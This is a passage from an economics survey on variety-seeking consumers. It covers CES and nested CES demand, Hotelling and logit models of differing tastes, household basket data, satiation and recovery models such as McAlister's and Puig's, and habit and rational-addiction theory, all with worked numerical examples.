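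Return to the person with six free hours and three activities worth 5, 4 and 3. With σ = 2, the best plan divides the time in the ratio 5 : 4 : 3, and each hour then yields

(√(5 × 5/12) + √(4 × 4/12) + √(3 × 3/12))² = 12,

which is just the sum of the three values. Now let the leisure centre list front crawl and breaststroke as separate activities, each worth 5. The sum becomes 17, and the value of the day rises from 72 to 102, although the pool, the swimmer and the strokes are the same as they were the day before. The best plan changes as well. It now has the person swimming for about three hours and 32 minutes instead of two and a half. If the centre listed ten strokes, an hour would be worth 57 and swimming would take up 88 percent of the day.

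A higher σ reduces the problem but does not remove it. At σ = 5, listing swimming twice still raises the value of the day by 13 percent. A bounded function limits the total distortion, but relabelling ten equally good things as twenty still adds 6.4 percent under the translog function above.

Benassy's function with ν = 0 gives no credit for the number of activities when they are equally good, but when they differ, the result depends on how they are listed. At σ = 2 the factor is then 1/n, so an hour of the best plan is worth the average of the listed values, which is 4. Listing swimming twice raises the average to 4.25, and splitting cooking into frying and baking lowers it to 3.75, although the activities themselves haven't changed.

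Dixit and Stiglitz admitted that symmetry was "a restrictive assumption". They noted that products often differ by degrees and that two close together are better substitutes than two far apart. They knew of models that place products at distances from one another but found the results hard to interpret in general terms.

### Nested CES

The usual response to this problem is to group similar goods into nests. A nested CES function uses one CES function to combine the goods within each nest into a single quantity, and another to combine those quantities across nests. Close substitutes can then have a high elasticity of substitution with each other and a low one with everything else.

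Suppose front crawl and breaststroke form a swimming nest with an elasticity of σₛ between them, while the elasticity between swimming, reading and cooking stays at 2. An hour split equally between the two strokes is then worth 5 × 2^(1/(σₛ−1)), and the best hour overall is worth that amount plus 7.

| Elasticity between the strokes | An hour of swimming | The best hour overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 | 17.0 |
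| 5 | 5.9 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 12.4 |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.0 | 12.0 |

Listing swimming twice is harmless only in the last row, where the modeller has already specified that the two strokes are the same good. Nesting therefore lets the modeller specify how similar the goods are, but he has to determine that similarity himself.

Matsuyama and Ushchev note that nested CES requires a partition, in which every good belongs to exactly one nest. He must therefore decide whether an afternoon with a recipe book counts as reading or cooking. He also needs an elasticity for each nest and another for substitution between nests. Within a nest, all pairs of goods are again equally close substitutes, so if he adds diving to the swimming nest, it must be as good a substitute for front crawl as breaststroke is. He can put nests inside nests, but then he needs more elasticities. Nesting by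 itself doesn't limit the gain from variety, though he could use a bounded function such as translog inside each nest.

Some of this, unlike ν, can be learned from behaviour. If people swam for two and a half hours before the centre split its listing and still do so afterwards, the strokes are close to perfect substitutes. If their swimming time rises towards three and a half hours, the strokes really are separate activities to them. For a new activity, the centre has to choose the nest before it can observe any behaviour. Suppose it is considering aqua jogging, which everyone agrees would be worth 5 an hour on its own. As a separate activity, aqua jogging would raise the value of the best hour from 12 to 17, but in the swimming nest, with an elasticity of 10, it would raise it only to 12.4.

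## One person who mixes, or many people who differ

All these functions describe a shopper who likes a mixture. But Dixit and Stiglitz wrote that their utility function could also represent a population in which different consumers use different varieties. The example of the 600 visitors showed that a leisure centre's totals for one day can fit either interpretation. The totals can continue to fit both however much prices change.

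### One favourite each

The oldest model of the second kind, in Hotelling's *Stability in Competition* (1929), spreads buyers evenly along a street with two shops. Each buyer takes one unit of the same article and pays the shop's price plus the cost of carrying it home. In his example, the street is 35 units long, carrying costs 1 per unit of distance, and the shops stand 4 units from the left end and 1 unit from the right. Prices settle at 36 in the left shop and 34 in the right. A buyer who lives 18 units from the left end pays 50 at either shop (36 + 14 or 34 + 16). Everyone to her left uses the left shop, and everyone to her right uses the right shop. If the left shop charged 2 more, the boundary would move by one unit, and only the people living in that stretch would change shops.

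Hotelling's street supports two shops although no buyer wants to use both. He meant the cost of carrying goods home to represent every reason a buyer might prefer one seller, including the quality of the goods, the seller's manner and belonging to the same church.

Lancaster and others replaced the street with a scale of product characteristics. Yoghurts might run from sour to sweet, with each buyer's ideal somewhere in between. She buys the yoghurt with the best balance between price and distance from her ideal. Lancaster remarked that modellers do not always explain why she can't buy two. On a real street, he noted, the reason is that nobody can be in two places at once. Thisse and Ushchev point out that such preferences are not convex.

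Sales patterns can distinguish a street of shops from a CES market. When one of ten shops on a street raises its price, the customers it loses go to the shops next door, whereas under CES they spread over all nine rivals. Anderson, de Palma and Thisse (1989), in *Demand for Differentiated Products, Discrete Choice Models, and the Characteristics Approach*, found that for every product to gain sales when any other becomes more expensive, the number of characteristics must be at least the number of products minus one, so ten yoghurts would need at least nine characteristics. As the number of shops grows, profit margins shrink towards zero if the shops are evenly spaced around a circle, but stay the same under CES.

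### The same demand from people who buy one thing

In other models, such as Perloff and Salop's, there is no street, and each person's liking for each product varies at random. Anderson, De Palma and Thisse (1988) proved that such a population can have exactly the same demand as a single CES consumer. The people in it choose according to a logit model, a standard way of predicting choices among separate options.

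Suppose each person has a sum y to spend on fruit and spends all of it on one kind. She can buy y/pᵢ units of fruit i, and each unit is worth vᵢ to her. She picks the fruit for which vᵢ·y/pᵢ is largest or, taking logarithms, the one with the largest

ln vᵢ + ln y − ln pᵢ.

The middle term is the same for every fruit, so it does not affect her choice. Now let ln vᵢ = μ·εᵢ, where each εᵢ is a separate random draw from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The scale μ measures how much tastes differ. At μ = 0.25, half of the people choosing between two fruits value their favourite at least 32 percent above the other. The Gumbel distribution is convenient because it gives a simple formula for the fraction of people who choose fruit i:

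Pᵢ = pᵢ^(−1/μ) / (p₁^(−1/μ) + … + pₙ^(−1/μ)).

Each of these people buys y/pᵢ units. Multiplying the two gives average purchases per head:

xᵢ = y·pᵢ^(−1−1/μ) / (p₁^(−1/μ) + … + pₙ^(−1/μ)).

A CES consumer with the same budget buys

xᵢ = y·pᵢ^(−σ) / (p₁^(1−σ) + … + pₙ^(1−σ)),

and the two expressions are identical when σ = 1 + 1/μ.

Suppose a thousand people each have £10 to spend on apples or pears, which cost £1 each, and μ = 0.25, so that σ = 5. At first, 500 people buy only apples and 500 buy only pears. When the price of pears rises to £1.10, the 94 or so people who preferred pears by less than 10 percent switch to apples, and the remaining 406 get about nine pears each instead of ten. Total sales are about 5,940 apples and 3,690 pears. A thousand CES shoppers with σ = 5 would buy the same quantities, with each spending £5.94 on apples and £4.06 on pears. In the first population, the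 1 in σ = 1 + 1/μ comes from people who keep buying pears but get fewer for their money, and the 1/μ comes from people who switch.

Conversely, *A representative consumer theory of the logit model* (Anderson, de Palma and Thisse, 1988) shows that a single variety-seeking consumer could generate the total demand of many buyers who differ in the way the logit model assumes. Her utility function includes entropy, a measure of how evenly she spreads her purchases.

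Firms would also charge the same markup in both cases. According to Thisse and Ushchev, if many firms sold to the logit population above, each would charge 1 + μ times its running cost. At μ = 0.25 that is a markup of 25 percent, the same as under CES with σ = 5. The result depends on the long upper tail of the Gumbel distribution, which leaves every product with some devoted customers however many rivals it has. If the logarithms of people's values followed a normal distribution, prices would fall towards running cost as the number of products grew.

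An economist with perfect records of prices and total sales therefore cannot tell whether CES demand comes from people who each buy a mix of goods or from people who differ in which good they buy. *Discrete choice cannot generate demand that is additively separable in own price* proves, however, that with three or more goods, people who each buy one unit of one good cannot produce total demand for a good that is the sum of an effect of its own price and an effect of the other prices. Finding demand of that form would rule out such buyers.

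People may also do some of both. Witajewski-Baltvilks (2018), in *Green Growth and Taste Heterogeneity*, gives every person a CES function but lets the values differ between people. When tastes are symmetric across goods, prices are equal and income is unrelated to taste, his formula for the price elasticity of a product's total sales comes to

1 + (σ − 1)(1 − H),

where σ is each person's own elasticity of substitution. H is the Herfindahl index, the sum of a person's squared budget shares, averaged over everyone. It is 1 for a person who buys a single product, 0.25 for one who divides her money equally among four, and near zero for one who spreads it evenly over hundreds. A market elasticity of 4 could mean that σ is 4 and everyone spreads spending very widely. It could also mean that σ is 5 and H is 0.25, or that σ is 7 and H is 0.5. To choose among these, an economist needs to see individual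 baskets.

### What household baskets look like

With the plain CES function, poor and rich households alike would buy every product. But in *An Engel Curve for Variety*, Li (2021) used Indian household data on food and found that households that spent more bought more varieties. (An Engel curve relates what a household buys to its total budget.)

Li argues that households add varieties because eating more of the same food brings diminishing returns, but each variety has a cost that depends on where they live. The set-up times in the earlier example have the same effect, since a person with twice as many free hours has room for twice as many activities. Li estimated that diets became more diverse between 1983 and 2009 mostly because variety became cheaper to obtain, and that the welfare gains were large. City households also faced lower costs for variety.

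The Engel curve is evidence of mixing within the household, since someone with one fixed favourite would spend extra money on more or better versions of it. But a household is often several people, and a richer family may buy more variety because it can afford both the lentils the son wants and the eggs the daughter wants. Li's model cannot measure differences between households because it gives all of them the same ranking of products.

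Neiman and Vavra (2019), in *The Rise of Niche Consumption*, measured those differences directly. They used records from about 170,000 American households, which logged nearly 700 million purchases of groceries and other household goods between 2004 and 2016. They counted each barcode as a product and calculated two Herfindahl indices for each of about a hundred categories, such as coffee or cosmetics. For the household index, they calculated a value from each household's annual spending and averaged those values. For the aggregate index, they pooled all households' spending before calculating.

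The two indices would be equal if every household bought the same mix of products as a representative consumer. The household index would be 1 if each household bought only one product. In Neiman and Vavra's charts, the household index is about 0.3 and the aggregate index about 0.004. These values are equivalent to splitting a household's spending equally among about three products and the whole market's spending equally among about 250. Individual households do buy a variety of products, but most of the variety in the market comes from differences between households.

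Over the twelve years, household concentration rose in three-quarters of categories, while aggregate concentration fell in 80 percent. Households were concentrating their spending on favourites that increasingly differed from one household to another. The same trends appeared within income, age, race and education groups, and when the researchers counted brands instead of barcodes. Yeo (2022) found that household baskets in Nielsen's consumer panel became less alike from 2005 to 2019. The study compared pairs of baskets using a score that is 1 when two households divide their spending identically and 0 when they have no product in common.

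These figures are annual, so a household index of 0.3 does not show whether anyone wants a mixture at one moment. A family that drinks one coffee until spring and another until autumn gets a lower index than one that never changes. So does a couple who each stick to a different favourite. Barcodes also separate package sizes, which few people would count as variety.

Neiman and Vavra attribute the trends mainly to the arrival of new products. In categories where the number of products grew by 50 percentage points more than in others, the ratio of the household index to the aggregate index grew by 40 points more, on average. When they counted only products that a household had bought in two consecutive years, household concentration rose by 5 percent instead of 29, and aggregate concentration rose instead of falling. This makes product turnover a good candidate for the cause, but it does not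 fully explain the rise in household concentration. In their model, a larger range of products alone slightly lowers household concentration. To match the rise, they also had to change other parts of the model, such as the cost of each extra variety, and several combinations of changes fit the data.

### Who gains from a longer list

Under CES with σ = 5, every shopper gains 19 percent when the number of varieties doubles. In the matching logit population, with μ = 0.25, the average value people get from their money also rises by 19 percent. But half of the people still prefer one of the old varieties and gain nothing. The other half find a better match among the new ones, with a median gain of 32 percent.

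The model that Neiman and Vavra fitted contains both sources of gain. Each household likes a mixture but incurs a cost for every product it uses, so it buys only the ones it likes best. A longer list of available products may lead it to buy more of them, and also lets it buy the same number but choose ones it likes better, which they call selection. They estimated that the number of available products grew by about 4.5 percent a year and that this made households better off by 0.56 percent a year, measured by spending in these categories. Selection accounted for 93 percent of the gain. That share depends on the assumed distribution of tastes and on the elasticity of substitution, which they inferred from firms' markups. They also inferred the growth in the number of products from the model, because thousands of barcodes with tiny sales made a direct count unreliable. Still, a model with a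 single representative household leaves out the gain from better matches between products and people with different tastes. Chai, Kiedaisch and Rohde (2017) likewise concluded that such models underestimate the value of product variety.

If people gain from variety only through a better match, a new product helps only if it differs from the old ones in a way that somebody cares about. A third shop beside one of Hotelling's two would save hardly anyone a walk, though it might lower prices. But the logit model gives every listed product its own random draw, so it counts the same apple sold under two labels as two chances of a good match. This is the same double counting that affected CES.

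The difference between the two readings matters when someone else fills the basket. Suppose there are ten equally priced varieties. If people are CES mixers with σ = 5, giving each of them only one variety makes them 44 percent worse off than giving them an equal share of all ten. If each person instead has one favourite and μ = 0.25, giving everyone an equal share of all ten makes them 44 percent worse off, on average, than giving each person their favourite. Total sales figures are the same in both cases, so whoever fills the baskets can't use them to choose between the two allocations.

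## Theory: satiation, recovery and the cycles they produce

The functions in the last three sections describe what people buy at one moment. Economists have to drop the assumption of time separability to explain why someone who had curry yesterday would rather have soup today.

### Stocks of sweetness and caffeine

McAlister (1981) proposed that people tire of attributes rather than products, in *A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior*, a working paper that became a journal article the following year. For example, each drink adds to a person's stocks of attributes such as sweetness and caffeine, and the stocks shrink as the body uses them up or the memory fades. In her illustration, a Coke contains nine units of caffeine, a Dr Pepper contains seven, and half of the stock remains the next day. Someone who has a Coke on Monday, another on Tuesday and a Dr Pepper on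 Wednesday has a caffeine stock of 9 after the first drink, 13.5 after the second and 13.75 after the third.

In general, if a person has a stock Iⱼ of attribute j and takes a drink containing xⱼ of it, the stock before the next drink is

rⱼ × (Iⱼ + xⱼ),

where rⱼ, the retention factor, lies between 0 and 1. The person has an ideal level Xⱼ for each stock and chooses the drink that brings the stocks closest to it. The utility of a drink is

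−[w₁(I₁ + x₁ − X₁)² + w₂(I₂ + x₂ − X₂)² + …],

where wⱼ is the importance of attribute j. A drink that brings every stock exactly to its ideal scores zero, and all other drinks score less.

Suppose a woman cares only about sweetness, her ideal stock is 10, and half of her stock remains the next day. Each day she can have either cola, which adds 8 units, or iced tea, which adds 2. On the first day cola brings her to 8 and tea only to 2, so she has cola. The next day she starts from 4. Cola would take her to 12 and tea to 6, and 12 is closer to 10, so she has cola again. On the third day she starts from 6. Cola would take her to 14 and tea to 8, so she has tea. That leaves her with 4 the next morning, and from then on she alternates between cola and tea.

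She alternates only because neither drink on sale can keep her stock at or very near 10 by itself, not because she likes change. If the shop began to sell a lemonade with 5 units of sweetness, she would drink it every day, because a daily glass would keep her stock there.

Her survey answers would also be misleading. Asked how sweet a drink she wanted, she would say 6 on a morning when her stock started at 4, and 4 on a morning when it started at 6. McAlister shows that a researcher who ignores the stocks will always underestimate the ideal level by the size of the stock at the time.

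Abel Jeuland had earlier proposed a model with a separate stock for each brand. In that model, drinking Pepsi for a week does not change the appeal of a Coke. In McAlister's model it does, because the two drinks share most of their attributes. Using attributes also reduces the problem of deciding which goods count as separate, since a cola sold under two labels adds the same sweetness under either one, though someone still has to choose which attributes to include.

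McAlister tested her model on 36 business students at the University of Washington in the autumn of 1978, over 81 days. Twice a week the students ranked ten best-selling soft drinks by how much they would like each one at that moment, and listed the soft drinks they had drunk since the last session. They also rated the ten drinks for carbonation, calories, sweetness, power to quench thirst and popularity with others. McAlister added a sixth attribute, whether the drink was a cola. She used data from the first 50 days to estimate each student's ideal levels and importance weights, and then tried to predict what the students drank in the last 30. For comparison, she estimated two versions of a model in which past drinks make no difference.

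The satiation model did better on every measure. It matched the students' rankings more closely, a difference significant at the 1 percent level, and it predicted more of their later choices. The later choices are the better test, because a model with fixed preferences can produce only one ranking per student, which puts it at a disadvantage in matching rankings that change.

McAlister's software could not estimate the retention factor, so she set it at one half for every student and attribute. She had no evidence for that figure and regarded it as a handicap that made the model's success more convincing. But because she fixed the factor, the study doesn't measure how fast anyone's satiation wears off. She had to estimate twelve numbers per student from 5 to 11 rankings, and 72 percent of the students said they considered things other than her attributes, most often taste. The stocks also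 left out the sweetness in cake and fruit. Because she compared her model only with models that ignore the past, the result is stronger evidence that past drinks have some influence than that satiation is the reason.

### Utility as an addition to what is left over

Baucells and Sarin (1999), in *A Paradox in Time Preference*, came to satiation through a problem with timing in the standard model, which adds up the utilities of different periods. Suppose that eating x pizzas in one period gives a utility of √x. Someone who eats a whole pizza in one period then gets 1. If she takes 100 equal bites a few seconds apart, and the analyst treats each bite as a period, she gets 100 × √0.01, which is 10. The arithmetic resembles that of the CES function, which made six hours much more valuable when someone divided them among a million activities, except that here she eats the same pizza throughout.

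Their remedy, which they developed in *Satiation in Discounted Utility* (2007), is to count only what today's portion adds to the satiation left over from earlier ones. If that satiation is y and today's portion is x, then

utility today = v(y + x) − v(y), and tomorrow's y = γ(y + x).

The function v has diminishing marginal utility, so the same portion adds less when y is high. The carry-over rate γ is the share of satiation that remains in the next period. When the periods are seconds apart, γ is close to 1, and the 100 bites add up to the value of one pizza. When the periods are far apart, γ is close to zero, and the formula becomes the standard one.

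Let v be the square root function and γ be 0.5. Suppose two equally good foods, A and B, each have their own satiation level, which starts at zero.

| Day | A every day | A, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Total | 1.97 | 2.62 |

Someone who eats A again on the second day starts from y = 0.5 and gains √1.5 − √0.5, or 0.52. If she eats B instead, A's leftover satiation falls to 0.25 by the third day, and eating A then gives her √1.25 − √0.25, or 0.62.

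If she keeps rotating through a list of equally good foods, her daily enjoyment settles at a level that depends on the length of the list and on the carry-over rate.

| Foods in the rotation | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

When satiation fades slowly (γ = 0.9), each of the first few doublings of the number of foods raises her daily enjoyment by about 41 percent, the same as in a CES function with σ = 3. But daily enjoyment can never exceed 1, the value of a food she has not eaten for a long time. When satiation halves every day, eight foods bring her within 6 percent of that limit, and a ninth adds very little.

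The formula also affects when it is best to consume a single good. Baucells and Sarin (2007) note in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation* that, without discounting, the best way to spread a fixed amount over time is to consume more in the first and last periods and a constant amount in between. With the square root and γ = 0.5, the best way to spread ten chocolates over five days is to eat two on the first day, one on each of the next three, and five on the last. It is better to eat more on the first day because there is no satiation left over from earlier chocolates, and on the last because doing so can't reduce the enjoyment of later ones.

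Baucells and Lin Zhao wrote *Everything in Moderation* (2020) because models of this kind had no axioms and no way to measure the starting level and the decay rate. Axioms here are conditions on people's choices that hold exactly when a given formula describes those choices. The starting level matters because someone who begins with y = 1 gets only 0.41 from her first portion, and an analyst who assumed she began at zero would conclude that she didn't much like the food.

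In Baucells and Sarin's formula, what a person has eaten in the past affects her choices only through the number y. At γ = 0.5, eating one portion yesterday gives y = 0.5, and so does eating two portions the day before yesterday instead, so she should make the same choices after either. If her choices differ, the formula cannot fit them at that γ, whatever the function v. If three portions the day before yesterday had the same effect as one yesterday, γ would be 1/3.

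### Separate rates for satiation and recovery

Puig objects that most earlier models link the speed of satiation to the speed of recovery, often by making them equal. Someone might tire of oysters quickly and take a long time to want them again, but tire of chocolate slowly and soon want it again. In his model, history-discounted utility, a person chooses one option or nothing in each period. Each time she chooses an option, its value to her is multiplied by λ. Each period she goes without it, its value is divided by β, until it returns to its full level. Both λ and β lie between 0 and 1, so a low λ means strong satiation and a low β means fast recovery.

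Puig's main example has three options worth 5, 4 and 3, the same values as swimming, reading and cooking, so suppose the person picks one of these each evening. Puig sets λ at 0.42 and β at 0.75 for all three. After an evening's swimming, another would be worth only 2.10. After one evening off it would be worth 2.80, after two 3.73, and after three 4.98, almost the original 5.

The table shows the best plan for nine evenings, which Puig calculated with a discount of 5 percent per evening, beside the choices of someone who picks the most enjoyable activity each evening.

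| Evening | Planning ahead | Picking the best each evening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swim, 5.00 | Swim, 5.00 |
| 2 | Read, 4.00 | Read, 4.00 |
| 3 | Cook, 3.00 | Cook, 3.00 |
| 4 | Rest, 0 | Swim, 3.73 |
| 5 | Swim, 4.98 | Read, 2.99 |
| 6 | Read, 3.98 | Cook, 2.24 |
| 7 | Cook, 2.99 | Swim, 2.79 |
| 8 | Read, 2.23 | Read, 2.23 |
| 9 | Swim, 4.96 | Cook, 1.67 |
| Total before discounting | 31.1 | 27.7 |

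The planner rests on the fourth evening although swimming would have brought her 3.73. Without the rest, each activity gets only two evenings off between uses, which restores it to 0.42/0.75², or 75 percent, of its previous value. The person who never rests therefore loses a quarter of her enjoyment with every round, and her total never exceeds about 47, however many evenings she has. The planner averages nearly 3 an evening. By the sixth evening she has made up for the enjoyment she gave up by resting. She does not rest on the eighth because too few evenings remain to benefit from it.

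Puig writes that with no final evening the pattern of swim, read, cook, rest would repeat forever. This is only approximately true, because the missing 0.4 percent accumulates. After fifty rounds the activities would be down to 80 percent of their full value, so the planner would need an extra rest now and then.

### What sets the length of the cycle

To bring an activity back to full value, the planner needs k evenings off, where λ/βᵏ = 1. That gives

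k = ln λ / ln β,

which is 3.02 in Puig's example. No activity can fill more than about one evening in four without eventually becoming worthless, so the best long-run plan gives each of the three activities about a quarter of the evenings and leaves the last quarter empty. With faster recovery, at β = 0.5, two evenings off would be enough, and she could repeat swim, read, cook without resting. At β = 0.9 each activity would need eight or nine evenings off, and she would need about nine activities to fill her time.

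A fourth activity worth 2 would therefore fill her empty evening and raise her average from about 3 to about 3.5. She would hardly ever choose a fifth worth only 1, or a sixth or a hundredth like it. A CES consumer, by contrast, would do a little of all hundred. The number of activities the planner uses depends on how much each use reduces an activity's value and how quickly that value returns. Puig notes that on the empty evening she would welcome any new activity she expected to enjoy at all. But this is because the others are still recovering, and she would be just as happy with an old activity that had fully recovered. Nothing in the formula makes her tire of the cycle itself, however many times she repeats it.

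Puig also applies his formula to antibiotics, where value stands for how sensitive a bacterium is to a drug. Sensitivity falls with each use of the drug and recovers during a break, so the best treatment alternates between drugs, even though nobody in this case has a taste for variety.

The result still depends on how the options are listed. If the leisure centre listed front crawl and breaststroke separately, and each recovered independently, the planner would use both strokes and never rest, and her average would rise from about 3 to about 4.25. If a swimmer actually tires of being in the water rather than of a particular stroke, she would not get that improvement. Modelling attributes, as McAlister does, would avoid this mistake because both strokes would share one stock.

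Whether people take breaks from consumption also depends on the form of the function. In Puig's model, the value of an activity that someone repeats every evening falls towards zero, and each use reduces all its later values by the same percentage. Under Baucells and Sarin's formula with a square root, the value of a food that someone eats every day settles at 0.41, and another portion always raises the total, whatever its effect on later portions. A person with that function would rotate among foods but never skip a meal. Both formulas predict rotation but differ on breaks, so evidence that people alternate does not show which is right.

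### Puig's axioms

Puig lists ten axioms and proves that a person's preferences satisfy all of them exactly when history-discounted utility describes those preferences. Several are standard, such as ranking all plans consistently and preferring more money to less. The distinctive ones concern the sum of money that would just compensate her for missing an activity. This sum must not rise after she does the activity or fall after a period without it. It can never exceed what she would have asked at the beginning, and its fall and recovery must each happen at a constant percentage rate. Another axiom, related to time separability but weaker, requires her to be indifferent between any plan and the stream of payments that would compensate her for each part of it.

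These conditions let us measure the rates. Suppose an extra pound is worth the same to her however much money she has, and she would ask £10 to miss her first evening of swimming, £4.20 the evening after a swim, and £5.60 if she has had one evening off since the swim. Then λ is 4.20/10, or 0.42, and β is 4.20/5.60, or 0.75.

They also show where the model could fail. If she misses swimming so badly after a month away that she would ask £12 to give it up, she violates the axiom on recovery. She also violates it if an evening of water polo does less to restore her appetite for swimming than an evening of cooking, because the model assumes that appetite for an activity recovers equally on any evening without it.

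### Short-sighted people and planners

In Puig's example, the short-sighted person does something different every evening and makes the mistake of never resting. In an example from Baucells and Sarin, short-sightedness instead leads to too little variety. A person chooses between two foods on each of ten days, and A is worth twice as much to her as B before any satiation. The example also includes a small amount of habit formation. On the second day A is worth 0.42 and B only 0.29, so she eats A if she considers only that day. She chooses A on every other day for the same reason, and by the tenth it is worth 0.32. Her total over the ten days is 3.91.

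Under the best plan, she eats B on the second day. She gives up 0.13, but A is then worth 0.54 on the third day instead of 0.39. By switching like this until the seventh day and then staying with A, she gets 4.16. If she simply alternates, but eats A on each of the last two days, she gets almost as much, 4.12. Eating A every day ranks 88th among the 1,024 possible sequences.

An observer cannot tell from the amount of switching alone whether someone is planning ahead. When the second-best option is nearly as good as the best, satiation leads even people who consider only their immediate enjoyment to switch. When it is much worse, only someone planning ahead will choose it, to enjoy the best one more later.

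People may also foresee that they will tire of something but underestimate how much. In an example from Baucells and Sarin, a shopper divides a budget of 100 between two goods, one of which satiates, for the next ten days. With an accurate forecast, she would spend about 25 on the satiating good. If she assumes that she will stay as hungry as she is now, she spends 50 on it. She then expects a total utility of 22.4 but gets 17.0, when she could have had 18.2.

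People who look only a few periods ahead may still not follow the best plan. Puig extends his model to people who plan only for the current period and the next k. Suppose that the swimmer follows the best plan for three evenings, and on the fourth looks three evenings ahead. She still does not rest, because most of the benefit of resting comes after the evenings she considers. Cooking again would bring her 1.26, and although it would spoil cooking for the rest of the week, she could swim on the seventh evening instead with almost no loss.

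A seller can do the planning for the buyer. Puig considers a seller who supplies all the options at no running cost and can change prices every period. The seller works out the best cycle, then prices the next option in it just below its current value to the buyer and the others just above theirs. Even a short-sighted buyer then follows the cycle, including the rests, when every option is priced just above its value to her. If the seller is as patient as she is, she consumes exactly what she would have chosen as a perfect planner, but the seller keeps nearly all of the value. When each variety also has a fixed cost, the faster buyers recover relative to how strongly they satiate, the fewer varieties the seller should offer.

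## Theory: habits, which pull against variety

Economists model habits, like satiation, with a stock of past consumption. But in habit models, a larger stock makes another portion more attractive instead of less.

### Enjoyment relative to what one is used to

In the simplest habit model, utility depends on how far consumption exceeds the amount the person is used to:

utility today = u(c − h), and tomorrow's h = αc + (1 − α)h.

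Here c is today's consumption and h is the habit, a weighted average of past consumption. The adaptation rate α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 1, the habit is what she consumed yesterday.

Suppose u is the square root function, α is 0.5, and a woman with no habit drinks one glass of wine. The next evening her habit is 0.5. The table compares that evening with an evening after no wine, and with the satiation formula from the last section at a carry-over rate of 0.5.

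| Second evening | Utility of one glass | Added by a second glass |
|---|---|---|
| No effect of the past | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Habit | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Satiation | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Habit and satiation both make a drinker's first glass tonight less enjoyable than her first glass last night. But habit also makes a second glass more worth having, so she wants more tonight because she drank last night.

If she has ten glasses for the two evenings, she does best to drink about 2.7 on the first and 7.3 on the second. This gives her a total utility of 4.08, compared with 3.82 if she drinks five each evening. Drinking less on the first evening weakens the habit against which she judges the second.

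Baucells and Sarin set the value of going without at −2.25 times the square root of the shortfall, because people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains. An evening without wine then has a value of −1.59 for her, a loss larger than the gain from her first glass. A habit therefore gives her a reason not to try too many different things, since she will miss each of them on the days she does something else.

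### A big dinner and the meals before it

In a 1973 paper on economic growth, Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal asked how consumption at one time changes the relative value of consumption at two other times. In *A Note on Complementarity Over Time*, Biswas repeats the example behind their work, in which a guest expecting a big dinner eats a heavier breakfast and a lighter lunch. This is distant complementarity, because the dinner makes breakfast more valuable relative to lunch. Under adjacent complementarity, the dinner makes lunch more valuable relative to breakfast.

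Satiation produces the guest's behaviour, since a big lunch would spoil his appetite for dinner more than a big breakfast would. The habit formula produces adjacent complementarity. A big lunch does more than a big breakfast to raise the standard by which he will judge dinner. But a large dinner will comfortably exceed that standard, so raising it reduces his enjoyment less than it would if dinner were small.

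Biswas thought Ryder and Heal's definition of complementarity was unusable. Under it, whether breakfast and supper are complements can depend on whether one compares breakfast with lunch or with high tea, and breakfast can be a complement to supper while supper is a substitute for breakfast. He preferred to ask whether more consumption at one time raises marginal utility at the other, which gives the same answer in both directions.

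### Rational addiction

Adjacent complementarity nevertheless became the basis of the best-known economic theory of addiction. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) call a person potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more later. They apply this definition to work, music and religion as well as to heroin, and assume that the consumer foresees the consequences and plans for them.

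Take smoking. Each pack adds to a stock of past smoking, and a fraction δ of the stock wears off each year. A larger stock makes another pack more attractive, but it also increases the future harm from smoking, which she counts as part of the price. She is potentially addicted only if the first effect is larger, which requires

(q + 2δ) × a > b.

Here q is the rate at which she discounts the future. One more unit of stock adds a to the marginal utility of smoking and b to the harm that a further unit of stock would do. An impatient person is more likely to meet the condition because later harm matters less to her. Someone whose stock wears off quickly is also more likely to meet it, because each pack does less lasting harm.

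When the addiction is strong enough, moderate smoking is unstable. Suppose a smoker chooses 0.3S − 1 packs a week, where S is her stock of past smoking, and a fifth of the stock wears off each year. (Becker and Murphy derive straight-line rules like this from quadratic utility functions.) With a stock of 10 she smokes two packs a week, which exactly replaces what wears off. If she starts with a stock of 9 instead, she smokes 1.7 packs, her stock shrinks a little faster every year, and after twenty years she stops. If she starts with 11, she smokes 2.3 packs at first and 4.0 after twenty years. In that case, if she has £50 a week for small pleasures and a pack costs £10, cigarettes rise from 46 to 80 percent of that budget.

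In a fuller version of the model, additions to the stock raise consumption by less as the stock grows, so consumption levels off at a high rate. Becker and Murphy therefore expect few people to keep consuming small amounts of a strongly addictive good, such as cigarettes or cocaine. They also expect people with identical preferences to end up consuming very different amounts, because a stressful period can push one person's stock past the tipping point.

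A planner who expects cigarettes to become more expensive next year smokes less this year, but someone who responds only to past smoking does not. As evidence of foresight, Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that health information had reduced American cigarette consumption per person by 34 percent eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report. This is good evidence that smokers took some account of later harm, but much weaker evidence that those who kept smoking were following the best plan for themselves. Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, propose instead that mechanisms such as attention affect behaviour independently of preferences. If they are right, the smoker who spends 80 percent of her budget on cigarettes may not prefer to do so.

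Becker and Murphy's model can also produce cycles if it includes a second stock. In their account of overeating, "eating capital" makes a person want to eat more and fades quickly, while weight makes her want to eat less and fades slowly. She eats more and more until she has gained enough weight to start dieting, then diets until she has lost enough to start overeating again.

### Tastes that reverse

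Benhabib and Day (1981), in *Rational choice and erratic behaviour*, found that a much simpler model could produce cycles, and also behaviour that never repeats. Day (1985), in *Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, restates their example. Suppose a woman spends a weekly income m on concerts and restaurant meals, each priced at 1 per unit. Her utility function makes her spend a fixed share of her income on concerts, but the share changes with experience. Next week's share is a constant k times the product of the amounts of the two goods she consumed this week. If this week's share is s, then

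next week's share = km² × s × (1 − s).

The product s(1 − s) is largest when she splits her money evenly. A week of even spending therefore gives her a strong taste for concerts, but a week of spending almost everything on concerts leaves her with little taste for them.

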